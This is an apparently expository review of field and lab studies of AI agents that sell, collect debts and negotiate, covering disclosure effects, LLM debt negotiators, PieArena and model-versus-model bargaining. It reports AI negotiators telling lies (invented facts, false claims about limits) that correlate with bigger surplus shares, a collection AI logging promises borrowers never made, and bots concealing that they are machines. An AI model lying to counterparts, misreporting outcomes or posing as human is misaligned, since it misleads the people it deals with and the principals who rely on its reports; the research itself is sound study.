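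A bot's behavior can also offset people's reluctance to cooperate with a partner labeled as AI. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China exchange messages and then play the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. Some partners were people, and others were versions of GPT-4 with selfish, cooperative or fair personas. The fair persona gave weight to both sides' results, but slightly more to its own. When participants knew they faced a machine, they cooperated with the fair version about as often as with people, and significantly less with the other two. The cooperative version consistently kept its promises, and many participants took advantage of it.

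The fair persona may not have abolished the label effect. Participants broke promises to the fair bot more often than promises to people, although they rated the bot as more trustworthy. Equal cooperation rates could therefore mean that the bot's good behavior offset some remaining prejudice. Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment without disclosing what the partner was, and the main results did not change. But participants in that version knew they might be facing a machine, whereas the partners of Facebook's bots believed they were dealing with a person.

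The label's effect may also depend on who makes the offer. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people at a laboratory in Osaka took turns making offers to divide 100 points, with the payoffs shrinking after each refusal. Participants' opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to an agent running on GPT-5.4. As responders, they accepted opening offers below 50 at similar rates, 85.3 percent from people and 86.0 percent from the AI. By contrast, Borthakur and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Fu and colleagues review, found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable ones from humans.

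In Fu and colleagues' study, the partner labelled an AI really was one, so the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of how the partner played. The AI opened with exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 cases, far more uniformly than a group of people would. The similar acceptance rates were therefore responses to different sets of offers. Participants may also have offered the AI less partly because of what they had learned about it in earlier rounds.

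A third group played under a rule that linked the AI's earnings to people's pay. These participants accepted 97.6 percent of the AI's low offers. Fu and colleagues interpret the higher acceptance rate as concern for the person who might benefit. Participants may instead have been concerned about their own pay, since the instructions mentioned only the participant's own payment, which might depend on an AI agent's earnings. The rule did not raise participants' own offers, which averaged 38.3 points. This fits the small effect of the delegate description in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment.

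### What the label does to a bot's score

A concealed bot's score reflects both its skill and the way people treat humans. The score can still show how skilled the bot is if it is compared with the scores of people who receive the same treatment. In the 2019 experiment, the concealed bot's 51 percent can be compared with the 46 percent for people whom participants knew to be people, because both partners were labeled human. Cicero's lead over its league opponents is a fair comparison for the same reason, since all the players passed for human. A concealed bot's score does not show how the bot would do once people knew about it.

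A disclosed bot's score, by contrast, may understate its skill. S++ drew more cooperation than people did when both had the same label, but it would look worse than a person if researchers had compared only its disclosed result, 41 percent, with the 46 percent for known humans. Likewise, if a language model does as well as a person when bargaining with students who know what it is, it may have bargained better than the person did. And if a company's bot sells less after disclosing on a call that it is a bot, the drop in sales does not show that it has become less skilled at selling.

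No standard correction converts a score earned under one label into a score under the other. The AI label reduced earnings by about 18 percent in three-player bargaining and cooperation by about ten percentage points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but had no detectable effect in the game with a shared pot. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for a bot that holds out as Facebook's did. People might refuse a stubborn machine more readily than a stubborn person, or they might take its stubbornness less personally and accept.

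To measure how the label affects a particular bot's results, researchers must test the same bot under both labels in the same negotiation. *Personality engineering with AI agents* proposes a related experiment that keeps an agent's persona constant and pairs it sometimes with a person and sometimes with another AI. That would show whether people and machines respond differently to the same agent. To measure how much the agent's success depends on passing for human, the researchers would also have to vary whether they tell people it is a human or an AI.

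## Automated calls to borrowers

A finance company in Asia varied what its sales bot disclosed about itself in calls to its own customers about real loans. Later field studies measured how much overdue money bots and employees collected. Collecting is harder than selling a loan because the borrower has to give up money.

### Selling a loan renewal

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a bot or an employee. According to Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, the company called people with high credit scores who had made 11 of their 12 monthly payments, and offered to renew their loan on special terms that were available for 24 hours. The calls were tightly structured, so they tested persuasion more than bargaining.

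The customers fell into six groups, which received calls from:

- employees whose recent sales were in the bottom fifth
- employees whose recent sales were in the top fifth
- the bot, without any disclosure
- the bot, disclosing at the start of the call
- the bot, disclosing at the end of the conversation
- the bot, disclosing once the customer had decided

The undisclosed bot sold about as many renewals as the best employees and four times as many as the weakest. When it said at the start of the call that it was a bot, sales fell by 79.7 percent, to roughly the level of the weakest employees. Disclosing this after the borrower had decided reduced sales very little.

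More than 56 percent of customers hung up after the opening disclosure, according to Leeuwis, but this explains only part of the drop in renewals. The remaining 44 percent or so bought about 20 percent as many renewals as everyone called by the undisclosed bot, so they bought only about half as often. *Frontiers* reports that customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The paper attributes the loss to prejudice against machines, since the bot was equally competent in every group.

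That is probably right, but no employee opened a call by claiming to be a machine. Any unexpected announcement at the start of a sales call gives people an easy moment to hang up, which could explain part of the loss.

Leeuwis also writes that 97 percent of customers did not realize they were talking to a machine, and calls this passing the Turing test. The summary gives neither the method behind the figure nor a matching figure for customers who suspected an employee of being a machine, so the 97 percent is closer to a rate of non-detection than to the result of an identification test. The bot had learned from the company's call-center recordings and spoke in a female voice with carefully adjusted pitch and speed. It predates voice agents built on large language models.

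Disclosure can have a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice bot call 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform, and disclosure lowered the response rate by about 11 percent. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports that drivers hung up more often when they knew the caller was a bot. But the two percentages measure very different decisions, because a driver who responds to a dispatcher may get paid work, while a customer who renews a loan takes on debt.

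### Collecting late payments in China

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large online lender in China with more than 22 million late debts, which entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022. The lender had used AI callers since 2018 and upgraded them five times during the study. The software sorted each reply from a borrower into one of seven categories and answered from a script. It asked for payment within two hours, and the only concession built into it was to extend the deadline to the end of the day.

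In the sample scripts, the AI caller names the lender but doesn't say that it is a machine. Choi and colleagues describe its synthetic voice as "easily recognized as not human" but did not measure whether borrowers recognized it. Borrowers hung up on the AI within ten seconds about as often as they hung up on employees, so either many didn't notice at once or they noticed but had reasons to stay on the line.

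One of the study's two comparisons uses a rule that permanently assigned the AI nearly all late debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal outstanding. Larger debts went to employees by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is hardly different from someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cut-off should come from the difference in treatment. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Choi and colleagues checked that borrowers' age, sex, education and credit score did not jump at the same point.

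The other comparison is a randomized experiment. Each month, the lender set aside a random tenth of its larger debts. Choi and colleagues analyzed the 147,424 cases in this group in which the borrower was late for the second time. Employees handled half of these cases throughout. The AI called the other half on days 2 to 5, and employees took over on day 6.

The table shows the percentage of the overdue amount that the lender had collected. Later payments count for slightly less, at a discount rate of 24 percent a year.

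| Days past due | Just below cut-off: AI | Just above: mostly employees from day 6 | Random: AI, then employees | Random: employees only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 58.1 | 65.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| 360 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

At the cut-off, permanent assignment to the AI reduced the amount the lender recovered by about 9 percentage points after a month and 5 after a year. In the randomized sample, the AI was 12 points behind on day 5. Employees then made up most of the difference, leaving a gap of 0.8 points on day 30, after adjustment for the calendar month, and 0.7 after a year.

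The calls on either side of the cut-off differed in more than who made them. Borrowers just above it received two to four times as many calls in the first 25 days as those just below it. Employees also called borrowers' relatives and colleagues much more often. On day 10, these calls made up about 17 percent of calls above the cut-off and under 2 percent below it.

The early gap at the cut-off is also hard to explain only by whether employees or the AI made the calls. On day 2, the AI also handled 80 percent of the debts just above the cut-off, and employees handled the other 20 percent. For that 20 percent to produce a gap of 3.8 points, employees would have had to collect about 19 points more than the AI, twice their advantage in the randomized sample. Employees may do better with very small debts, but the lender may also have treated debts above the cut-off differently in other ways.

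The randomized sample is therefore better evidence about the caller's effect, especially on day 2, when neither the AI nor employees called borrowers' relatives or colleagues much. The AI collected a third less than employees that day. Employees called each borrower 6.1 times on average, compared with 4.8 for the AI, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer wait between AI calls accounts for only 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap.

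The lender wanted profit as well as repayments, and the AI saved on wages. After subtracting callers' pay, Choi and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and human callers from about the eighth month for debts near the cut-off. For larger debts, weighted by size, the AI still did slightly worse after a year. These figures leave out the cost of developing the software and of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers.

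### Weak skill or a weaker obligation

The AI and the employees both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. On the first call they answered, 44 percent of borrowers called by the AI made that promise, compared with 65 percent of those called by an employee. Of those who promised the AI, 34 percent paid by the end of the day, compared with 54 percent of those who promised an employee.

Employees could record a promise to pay by the end of the next day, so some of the promises they recorded weren't yet due, and the true gap in keeping promises could be even wider. But the AI sometimes recorded promises that borrowers hadn't made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as promises and found no promise in 16 of them. If those 16 percent paid as often as borrowers who had promised nothing (22 percent), borrowers who had really promised the AI to pay did so about 37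 percent of the time, still far below the 54 percent for employees.

Choi and colleagues suggest two explanations and don't choose between them. The AI may have been less persuasive and less able to hold borrowers' attention or handle complicated situations. Its calls averaged 28 seconds, compared with 47 for employees, and varied less in length. Borrowers may also have felt less bound by a promise to a machine. Those who made a promise to the AI were 13 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't, compared with a difference of 25 points for employees.

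This pattern fits borrowers feeling less obligated, but it could also come from the automated caller being less persuasive. The researchers point out that borrowers chose whether to promise. A good persuader may get promises from people who have really decided to pay.

The fourth version of the AI obtained about 11 points more promises than the first and collected 3 points more money by day 5. Those gains equal about half the average gap in promises but only a quarter of the average gap in money. The extra promises may have been worth little, or the new version may just have counted more replies as promises. A clearer test would have employees and the AI speak through the same synthetic voice, so that borrowers could not hear which one was calling.

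The AI's calls also seem to have made borrowers more likely to miss later payments. Of the borrowers the AI called first, 62.7 percent missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4 percent of those who dealt only with employees. A year later the figures were 50.5 and 49.2 percent. Because the lender assigned the callers at random, the AI's calls are the likely cause of the difference.

Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with an AI is uniquely damaging. They found no lasting harm from other weak starts, such as a first call at the weekend or from a new employee. But those starts produced a gap of only 1 to 1.5 points on day 2. About 6 percent of the AI's day-5 gap remained after a year. The same share of a 1.5-point gap would be less than 0.1 points, far too small for the study to detect. The researchers acknowledge that an employee as ineffective as the AI might have done similar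 lasting damage.

### Undisclosed collectors that did better

Fang, Chang and colleagues found the opposite in two randomized field experiments with a loan-collection firm, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*. Their AI collected 49 to 94 percent more than employees when it was instructed to show positive emotion toward borrowers who were slightly late and negative emotion toward those who were repeatedly late. When the emotions were reversed, it collected less than employees did. Luo, who led the 2019 sales experiment, is one of the researchers.

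The firm did not tell borrowers that the caller was an AI, and the study's abstract does not report what share of them noticed. The journal's manuscript number dates from 2024, so the bot is probably at least that old.

These percentages are relative to what employees collected, while Choi and colleagues mostly report percentage points of the debt. The results still conflict when both are expressed as relative percentages, since their AI collected 33 percent less than employees on day 2.

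The two callers were quite different. Fang and colleagues' AI displayed the required emotions more accurately than employees did, which suggests a fairly expressive voice. The Chinese lender's AI had an obviously synthetic voice, and its scripts stayed the same however late the borrower was. If matching the tone to the borrower helps as much as Fang and colleagues found, a caller that never adjusts its script loses much of that benefit.

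The employees may also have differed. Fang and colleagues' experiments compared how faithfully each side displayed a required emotion. Showing anger or warmth on demand all day is tiring, and people do it unevenly. The lender's employees had conversation templates but didn't need to follow them strictly, and part of their pay depended on what they collected. An AI could outperform employees who struggle to follow a good instruction and still do worse than employees who can choose their own approach.

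Tone also mattered in five field experiments with 123,946 bot calls, which Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*. Gentle and stern tones both persuaded more people than a flirtatious one, but no voice worked best everywhere. The effects varied with the customer, the price and the day of the week.

Fang and colleagues' AI also shows the difference between following an instruction and pursuing a goal. It kept displaying the unsuitable emotion even though this brought in less money. An employee who noticed that anger was driving a borrower away could disobey the instruction and soften in order to collect more. When the AI did collect more, much of the credit belonged to whoever had matched the emotion to the borrower.

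### Language models as debt negotiators

The scripted caller at the Chinese lender could hardly concede anything. Language models tend to concede too much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, had 14 models negotiate for a creditor with a debtor played by another model. The two sides had to settle four terms:

- a discount of up to 30 percent
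- the share to pay immediately, from 5 to 50 percent
- the deadline for that payment, up to 14 days
- the number of monthly installments, from 3 to 24

Two finance professionals did the same task for comparison. They recovered 98.5 percent of the debt on average, while the models recovered 87 to 96 percent. The professionals' debtors would have repaid the first quarter of the debt in about 17 days, and the models' debtors in 21 to 51 days. The prompt had stressed that concessions cost the company money.

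The concessions often didn't help the debtors either. Giving a debtor more time is a poor concession if the debtor mainly needs a smaller first payment. Wang and colleagues projected each debtor's finances over the following two years and combined the results into an index of financial health. The professionals did better than 12 of the 14 models on this index and better than all 14 on the index for the creditor. On these measures, most models' deals were worse for both sides, on average, than the professionals' deals.

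Two added modules reduced the problem. One sorted the debtor into one of four groups and set a strategy, and the other checked each proposal before the debtor saw it. Together they raised the combined index for both sides by nearly 10 percent. As in Cicero, planning the offer separately from writing the message helped the system stick to its objective.

*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark with less cooperative debtors. They are based on 1,000 real collection conversations and differ in temper, way of speaking and misunderstandings of the law. A language model played the debtors, and 16 models, none newer than 2025, acted as collectors. Most collectors reached agreement less than 75 percent of the time. GPT-4o did best, at 89 percent, and Claude 4.0 reached 44 percent. Across all models, the success rate was 86 percent with cooperative debtors and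 53 percent with confrontational ones, who were the largest group.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the models' low collection rates that the models concede too much to get agreements. But those rates closely follow the success rates, which suggests that failed negotiations count as zero. GPT-4o, for example, collected 85.5 percent overall with an 89 percent success rate, or about 96 percent of the debt per agreed deal. By the same calculation, every model secured between 93 and 98 percent. Most of the uncollected debt therefore came from debtors who never agreed. The models may still have conceded too much on timing or the size of the first payment, which the collection rate doesn't measure.

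The researchers also trained their own small model, DebtGPT, which reached agreement 84 percent of the time. During training, it simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and learned to prefer replies that led to better deals and more satisfied debtors. Facebook's bots used similar rollouts, and DebtGPT carries the same risk of failing with real people because it faced only simulated debtors in training and testing.

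### Voice agents that speak from a list

Some developers use a language model for collection calls but limit the system to scripts written in advance. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (2025) describes one such system, built from recorded calls at a major bank. A language model writes new scripts, and the system retrieves a suitable one during the conversation.

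*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai voice agent that can say only sentences its client has approved. A typical catalogue has 57 sentences, and a language model chooses among them and decides when to look up an account or record a promise to pay. After training, the agent passed 40 of 43 scripted test scenarios, up from 15. The tests checked whether it followed the required procedure, for instance by confirming the borrower's identity before mentioning the debt. They did not measure repayments, so they can't show whether such an agent would close the gap that Choi and colleagues found.

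As Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, so an undisclosed sales bot like the one from 2019 would break that rule. Concealment may also become less useful where it remains legal. Choi and colleagues suggest that once people can't tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume that every caller is an AI and cooperate less with all of them, including human employees.

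## Language models against business school students, 2026

In PieArena, a set of negotiation tests by Zhu and colleagues, business school students knew they were bargaining with a language model, so its results did not depend on passing for a person. The AI label may even have worked against the model, as it did in the three-player bargaining game.

The model was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The students were finishing negotiation courses at an American business school. They were invited to complete one of their exercises "with an AI chatbot" or write a short reflection on reading materials instead. Those who chose the chatbot may have been more at ease with AI than their classmates. They bargained on a website that showed their private instructions, a chat window and a round counter.

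### A property sale and a job offer

In the first exercise, the student sold a small property to GPT-5. They negotiated only the price, so any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other. The lowest price the seller could accept and the highest the buyer could pay were $200,000 apart, and each side knew only its own limit.

The second exercise was a job offer with seven terms, including salary, bonus, start date, location and assignment. Each side had a private table of points, and because the tables differed, both could gain by trading. Suppose a later start date loses the recruiter 1,000 points and gains the candidate 3,000. If the candidate in return accepts a salary cut that moves 2,000 points to the recruiter, both end up 1,000 points ahead. Neither can spot this trade without learning something about the other's table.

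The two sides had up to six rounds of messages. To close a deal, one side submitted a complete list of terms and the other had to send back the same list. This rule prevented the mismatched final entries that had spoiled many sessions with earlier bots that bargained over dividing items.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two versions. The base version saw its instructions and the conversation. The "pro" version took two additional steps before each message, and the student saw neither:

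1. GPT-5 wrote a summary of the talks. It listed both sides' current offers, the best package the student had offered so far, the terms on which the student seemed to resist or give way, and the student's likely limits, with guesses marked as guesses.
2. From this summary it wrote a plan for the round, with a goal, tactics and a package to propose. If the student had retreated from a better offer, the plan was to hold the student to it.

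Cicero relied on a separate planning program. Here the same language model did everything, and the additional steps only gave its work an order.

| Exercise | Version | Sessions | Students' average surplus | GPT-5's average surplus | GPT-5's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property sale | Base | 34 | $83,721 | $116,279 | 58.1% |
| Property sale | Pro | 34 | $75,176 | $124,824 | 62.4% |
| Job offer | Pro | 40 | 28,388 points | 22,682 points | 46.2% |

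In the property sale, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus across both versions (95 percent interval about 56 to 65). Its lead is statistically clear in each version separately, but the difference between the versions could be due to chance.

GPT-5's lead may not reflect better bargaining, because the students always sold the property and GPT-5 always bought it. In another PieArena exercise, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job, and 13 language models played both roles. The researchers' statistical model implies that two equally skilled language models would split the surplus from the job about 62 to 38 in favor of one of the roles, so a role can be worth as much as GPT-5's whole lead. No two students played the property sale against each other, so nobody knows which role it favors, or by how much.

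The rewards may also have affected the results, because students who completed a deal entered a lottery for $200 whatever the terms, which gave them a small reason to prefer a poor deal to none. But they also had reasons to try hard, including individual feedback and a written assignment about their own performance.

Both samples contain only sessions that ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues selected 68 of the 82 property deals reached in 89 sessions, and 40 of the 51 job deals reached in 55, so that each combination of conditions appeared equally often. Leaving out failures distorts the results less here than it did with Facebook's bots, because both sides get a surplus of zero when a session fails. Counting the failures would lower both sides' average surplus by about 8 percent but would not change how they split it.

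### What 40 sessions can detect

In the job offer, the students averaged a slightly larger share, 53.8 percent, but the difference was not significant. Zhu and colleagues write that trained students "do not outperform GPT-5", which is a weaker claim than saying the two were equal. The 95 percent interval for the students' share runs from 44.5 to 62.9 percent, so the data are compatible with anything from an 11 percentage point lead for GPT-5 to a 26 point lead for the students.

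The sample was too small for a more precise estimate because sessions varied widely. With seven terms to settle, one side can end up with nearly everything, and a typical session was about 30 percentage points away from the average share. The researchers calculated that 40 sessions give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.465 standard deviations, which is about 14,000 points, or a split of roughly 64 to 36. A lead as large as GPT-5's in the property sale would have been statistically significant only slightly more than half the time.

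To show that two negotiators are about equal, researchers have to name in advance the largest difference they would ignore and then show that the true difference is smaller. With a margin of 5 points either side of an even split, this would take around 300 sessions. Zhu and colleagues also report that their data are 3.1 times as likely if there is no difference as under an alternative that allows for a range of differences. They call this moderate evidence of parity but conclude only that there is "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference". In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the agent "matches or exceeds" the human baseline.

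The students sold the property in class, but they negotiated the job offer as a take-home assignment, right after coaching on how to find trades between several issues. The coaching, the extra time or a second chatbot open in another window could explain their better result on the job offer, so it would also be wrong to conclude that GPT-5 is good at haggling over prices and mediocre at complex deals.

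### Joint gains and lost agreements

PieArena has one test of people against people, in which 23 pairs of students negotiated another job offer and achieved 87.4 percent of the largest possible joint surplus. Zhu and colleagues then had each of the 13 models negotiate the same offer 20 times with a copy of itself.

In their base versions, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) scored 94 to 96 percent, significantly better than the students. Six models did significantly worse than the students, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 80.0 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) at 75.4 percent. No model did significantly worse than the students in its pro version. The researchers conclude that the additional steps mostly help weaker models, by making poor results rarer.

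Those percentages are scores in agreed deals, and some models that improved on that measure got worse overall, when failures are counted as zero. The pro version of Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 75.4 to 86.0 percent in agreed deals, but its overall score fell from 75 to 52 percent because it reached a valid agreement in only 12 of 20 sessions, down from 20 of 20. Grok 3 (February 2025) improved from 85.4 to 96.2 percent in agreed deals but fell from 81 to 72 percent overall. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 76 to 90 percent overall. The planning steps may have made some models hold out too long. They may also have caused more mistakes in the final terms, since an agreement counted only if both sides recorded identical terms.

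### Errors behind the scores

Zhu and colleagues also had the models negotiate with one another over a job offer, the homeowner's price and a license for an invention. In the license negotiation, both sides can gain from a different kind of trade, a payment that depends on regulatory approval, because the inventor thinks approval is more likely than the firm does. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 60 percent and the firm puts it at 20 percent. A $10 million bonus on approval is then worth $6 million to the inventor and costs the firm $2 million in expectation.

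The table shows how reliably some of the base models handled these sessions. The arithmetic figures cover only the job offer and the license, where a model had to calculate the value of its own deal.

| Model | Released | Agreement rate | Deals no worse than fallback | Correct arithmetic | Valid final output | Lies per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96.1% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 23 |
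| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 96.5% | 100% | 80.0% | 99.8% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 95.8% | 100% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 93.5% | 100% | 83.0% | 68.3% | 27 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 93.3% | 98.0% | 15.3% | 100% | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 5.4% | 98.6% | 33 |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | June 2025 | 78.9% | 95.0% | 44.8% | 78.1% | 23 |

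GPT-4.1 almost never calculated the value of its own deal correctly, yet nearly all its deals were at least as good as its fallback. It could evidently recognize an acceptable deal without being able to add up the points, but a negotiator that can't add them up will have trouble choosing the better of two packages. A buyer who compared only agreement rates would rank GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 equally.

The invalid outputs are less serious than they look, because Claude Opus 4.5 often added explanations to an otherwise correct final answer, which the researchers' software could repair. Without that repair, the added text might cause errors if a company connected such a model directly to its ordering system.

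Instructions to plan didn't help with arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) fell from 80.0 to 56.8 percent in its pro version, perhaps because the summaries and plans lengthened the text it had to track. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these rates describe the models of 2025.

### Lies and the share of the surplus

A language model, GPT-5, also counted the lies. It read each conversation and both sides' private instructions, without being told which models were negotiating, and listed every false statement that a negotiator presented as fact. The count covered invented facts (such as a boss's refusal that appears nowhere in the instructions), false claims about the speaker's own limits or alternatives, and false claims about the rules. It excluded arithmetic errors and vague remarks such as "budget is tight".

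Two people scored 96 of the conversations for comparison. GPT-5's counts correlated with their average at 0.755, while the two people's counts correlated with each other at 0.64. But the eight models the researchers tried as judges agreed poorly with each other, and three of them correlated with the people at only 0.21 to 0.25, so the rates in the table are rough. GPT-5 was also judging models from its own maker, OpenAI. This doesn't seem to have biased the counts in their favor, since OpenAI's judges counted slightly more lies by OpenAI's models than other judges did.

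Lying was often more common when only a price was at stake. o4-mini (April 2025), set to reason at length, told 6 lies per 100 messages in the job offer and license negotiations, compared with 47 in the price haggle. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over one price leaves little to argue about except claims that the other side can't check, such as a rival quote. The count also depends on how sparse the instructions are. A made-up rival quote counts as a lie whether the model improvised it because hagglers usually mention one or invented it to push the price down.

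Across 3,270 deals in the job offer and license exercises, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with getting 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. This estimate controls for which two models were negotiating, so it doesn't simply reflect stronger models lying more. The association is small, since a negotiator who told 50 more lies per 100 messages than the opponent would get only about 1.6 points more, while the 13 models' average shares in these exercises ranged from 36.5 to 58.9 percent.

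The association between lying and earning more does not show that the lies earned the money, because a model that bargains hard in a session may both bluff more and concede less. The analysis also leaves out failed sessions, so it misses any deals that lies destroyed. In the price haggle, the pro version of GPT-4.1 told 62 lies per 100 messages, up from 38, and its share fell from 52.0 to 46.4 percent, though its opponents had gained the planning steps too.

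All these figures come from models negotiating with models, so they don't show how often GPT-5 lied to the students or whether it profited when it did.

### Similar totals from different behavior

A near tie like the one in the job offer reveals little about how each side bargained. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* shows how players bargained by recording every proposal, including the refused ones. In groups of three, 216 people traded colored chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colors. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals per game, and could not send messages. They kept their gains in real money.

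The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of three copies of a language model. In games with three colors, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o (May 2024) achieved 62 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) did worse, with 42 to 45 percent across the games.

People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o tended to offer more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss to itself, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Both habits can produce the same total gain because the price only affects how the two players split it. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the seller and 90 cents to the buyer, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. Trading five blue chips for five green ones gains the seller $1.50 and the buyer $2.00, for a total of $3.50. Trading them for only three green ones gains the seller $0.50 and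 the buyer $3.00, which is the same total.

A group of generous traders therefore loses nothing overall, and each player benefits from the others' generosity when they propose. The same player would do badly among people who ask for more and give less. People and models never played each other, so the similar totals don't show how GPT-4o would have done against people. Generosity also had a drawback within the groups, since GPT-4o often gave away chips early and then lacked them when a better offer came along.

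Many people said they had tried to maximize profit, and others said they had aimed for fair or cooperative trades, but neither self-reported strategy was associated with higher earnings.

The almost even split in the job offer could mean that the students and GPT-5 were equally skilled. It could also mean that GPT-5 calculated the value of packages perfectly but conceded too easily, while the students calculated badly but held firm. The difference matters to a company choosing a negotiator, because a well-prepared opponent would find it easy to exploit GPT-5 in the second case.

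### The 15,000 simulated negotiations

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 5, 2026) relays a university news roundup about which of five leading AI models comes out ahead when two of them bargain. It doesn't name the models or give the title of the research. Its numbers match those in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (April 2026), for which Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, most of them at Yale, ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from the first half of 2025. Those models were no longer the leading ones by December 2026.

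Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 goods. All five received the same advice, which included opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions. They had ten rounds and made formal offers separately from their chat messages, so the binding price was always clear. The table covers the 400 goods for which a zone of possible agreement existed. The overall figures count failed negotiations as zero.

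| Model | Released | Buyer's share in agreed deals | Buyer's share overall | Seller's share in agreed deals | Seller's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | March 2025 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
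| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Unlike PieArena's human sessions, the analysis measures the same negotiators in both roles. Sellers took 63 percent of the surplus on average, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the rule that the seller names a price first. If the property sale favored sellers in the same way, GPT-5's 60 percent as a buyer would be more impressive than it looks. But either side could speak first in that exercise, so the comparison is loose.

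Facebook's bots had lost many deals by being too tough. As a seller, o3 opened at 3 times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, yet it had the highest agreement rate, 95.6 percent. This is because o3 gave up more than half of its remaining margin each round, whereas Facebook's combined bot repeated its demand. The opening price was also less extreme than it sounds, because the minimum prices were well below market value. For the goods that came from Craigslist, three times the minimum is only a little more than the original asking price.

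As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but closed the fewest deals, 86.4 percent. Pressure from o3 sometimes led weaker sellers to accept a loss when no price could have suited both sides.

A larger tournament appears to contradict this. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, collected instructions for negotiating agents from the public and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that warm agents consistently did better, and that aggressive ones sometimes got strong terms but more often ended without a deal. The two findings may be compatible, because an agent told to be aggressive may refuse to move at all, while o3 opened high but made large concessions. No people bargained in either tournament, and a person who hears a high opening price may leave.

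Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (April 2025). Training the models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their agreement rate. After reward training against GPT-4.1, the models recovered their agreement rate but lost part of the gain in surplus. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. In 2017, reward training had the opposite effect on Facebook's bots, which got better deals but reached fewer of them.

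## Claude agents that trade and sell for people

When an agent trades for a real person, the person whose money or belongings are at stake is called the principal. Getting a good price is only part of the agent's task, because the principal may have wanted something else. The principal may also be unable to tell what a better agent would have obtained. Since 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested such agents with its own staff and, in one case, with a newsroom. Everyone knew the agents were AI, so these experiments did not test whether they could pass for human.

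### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their possessions for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Those answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's chat platform without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

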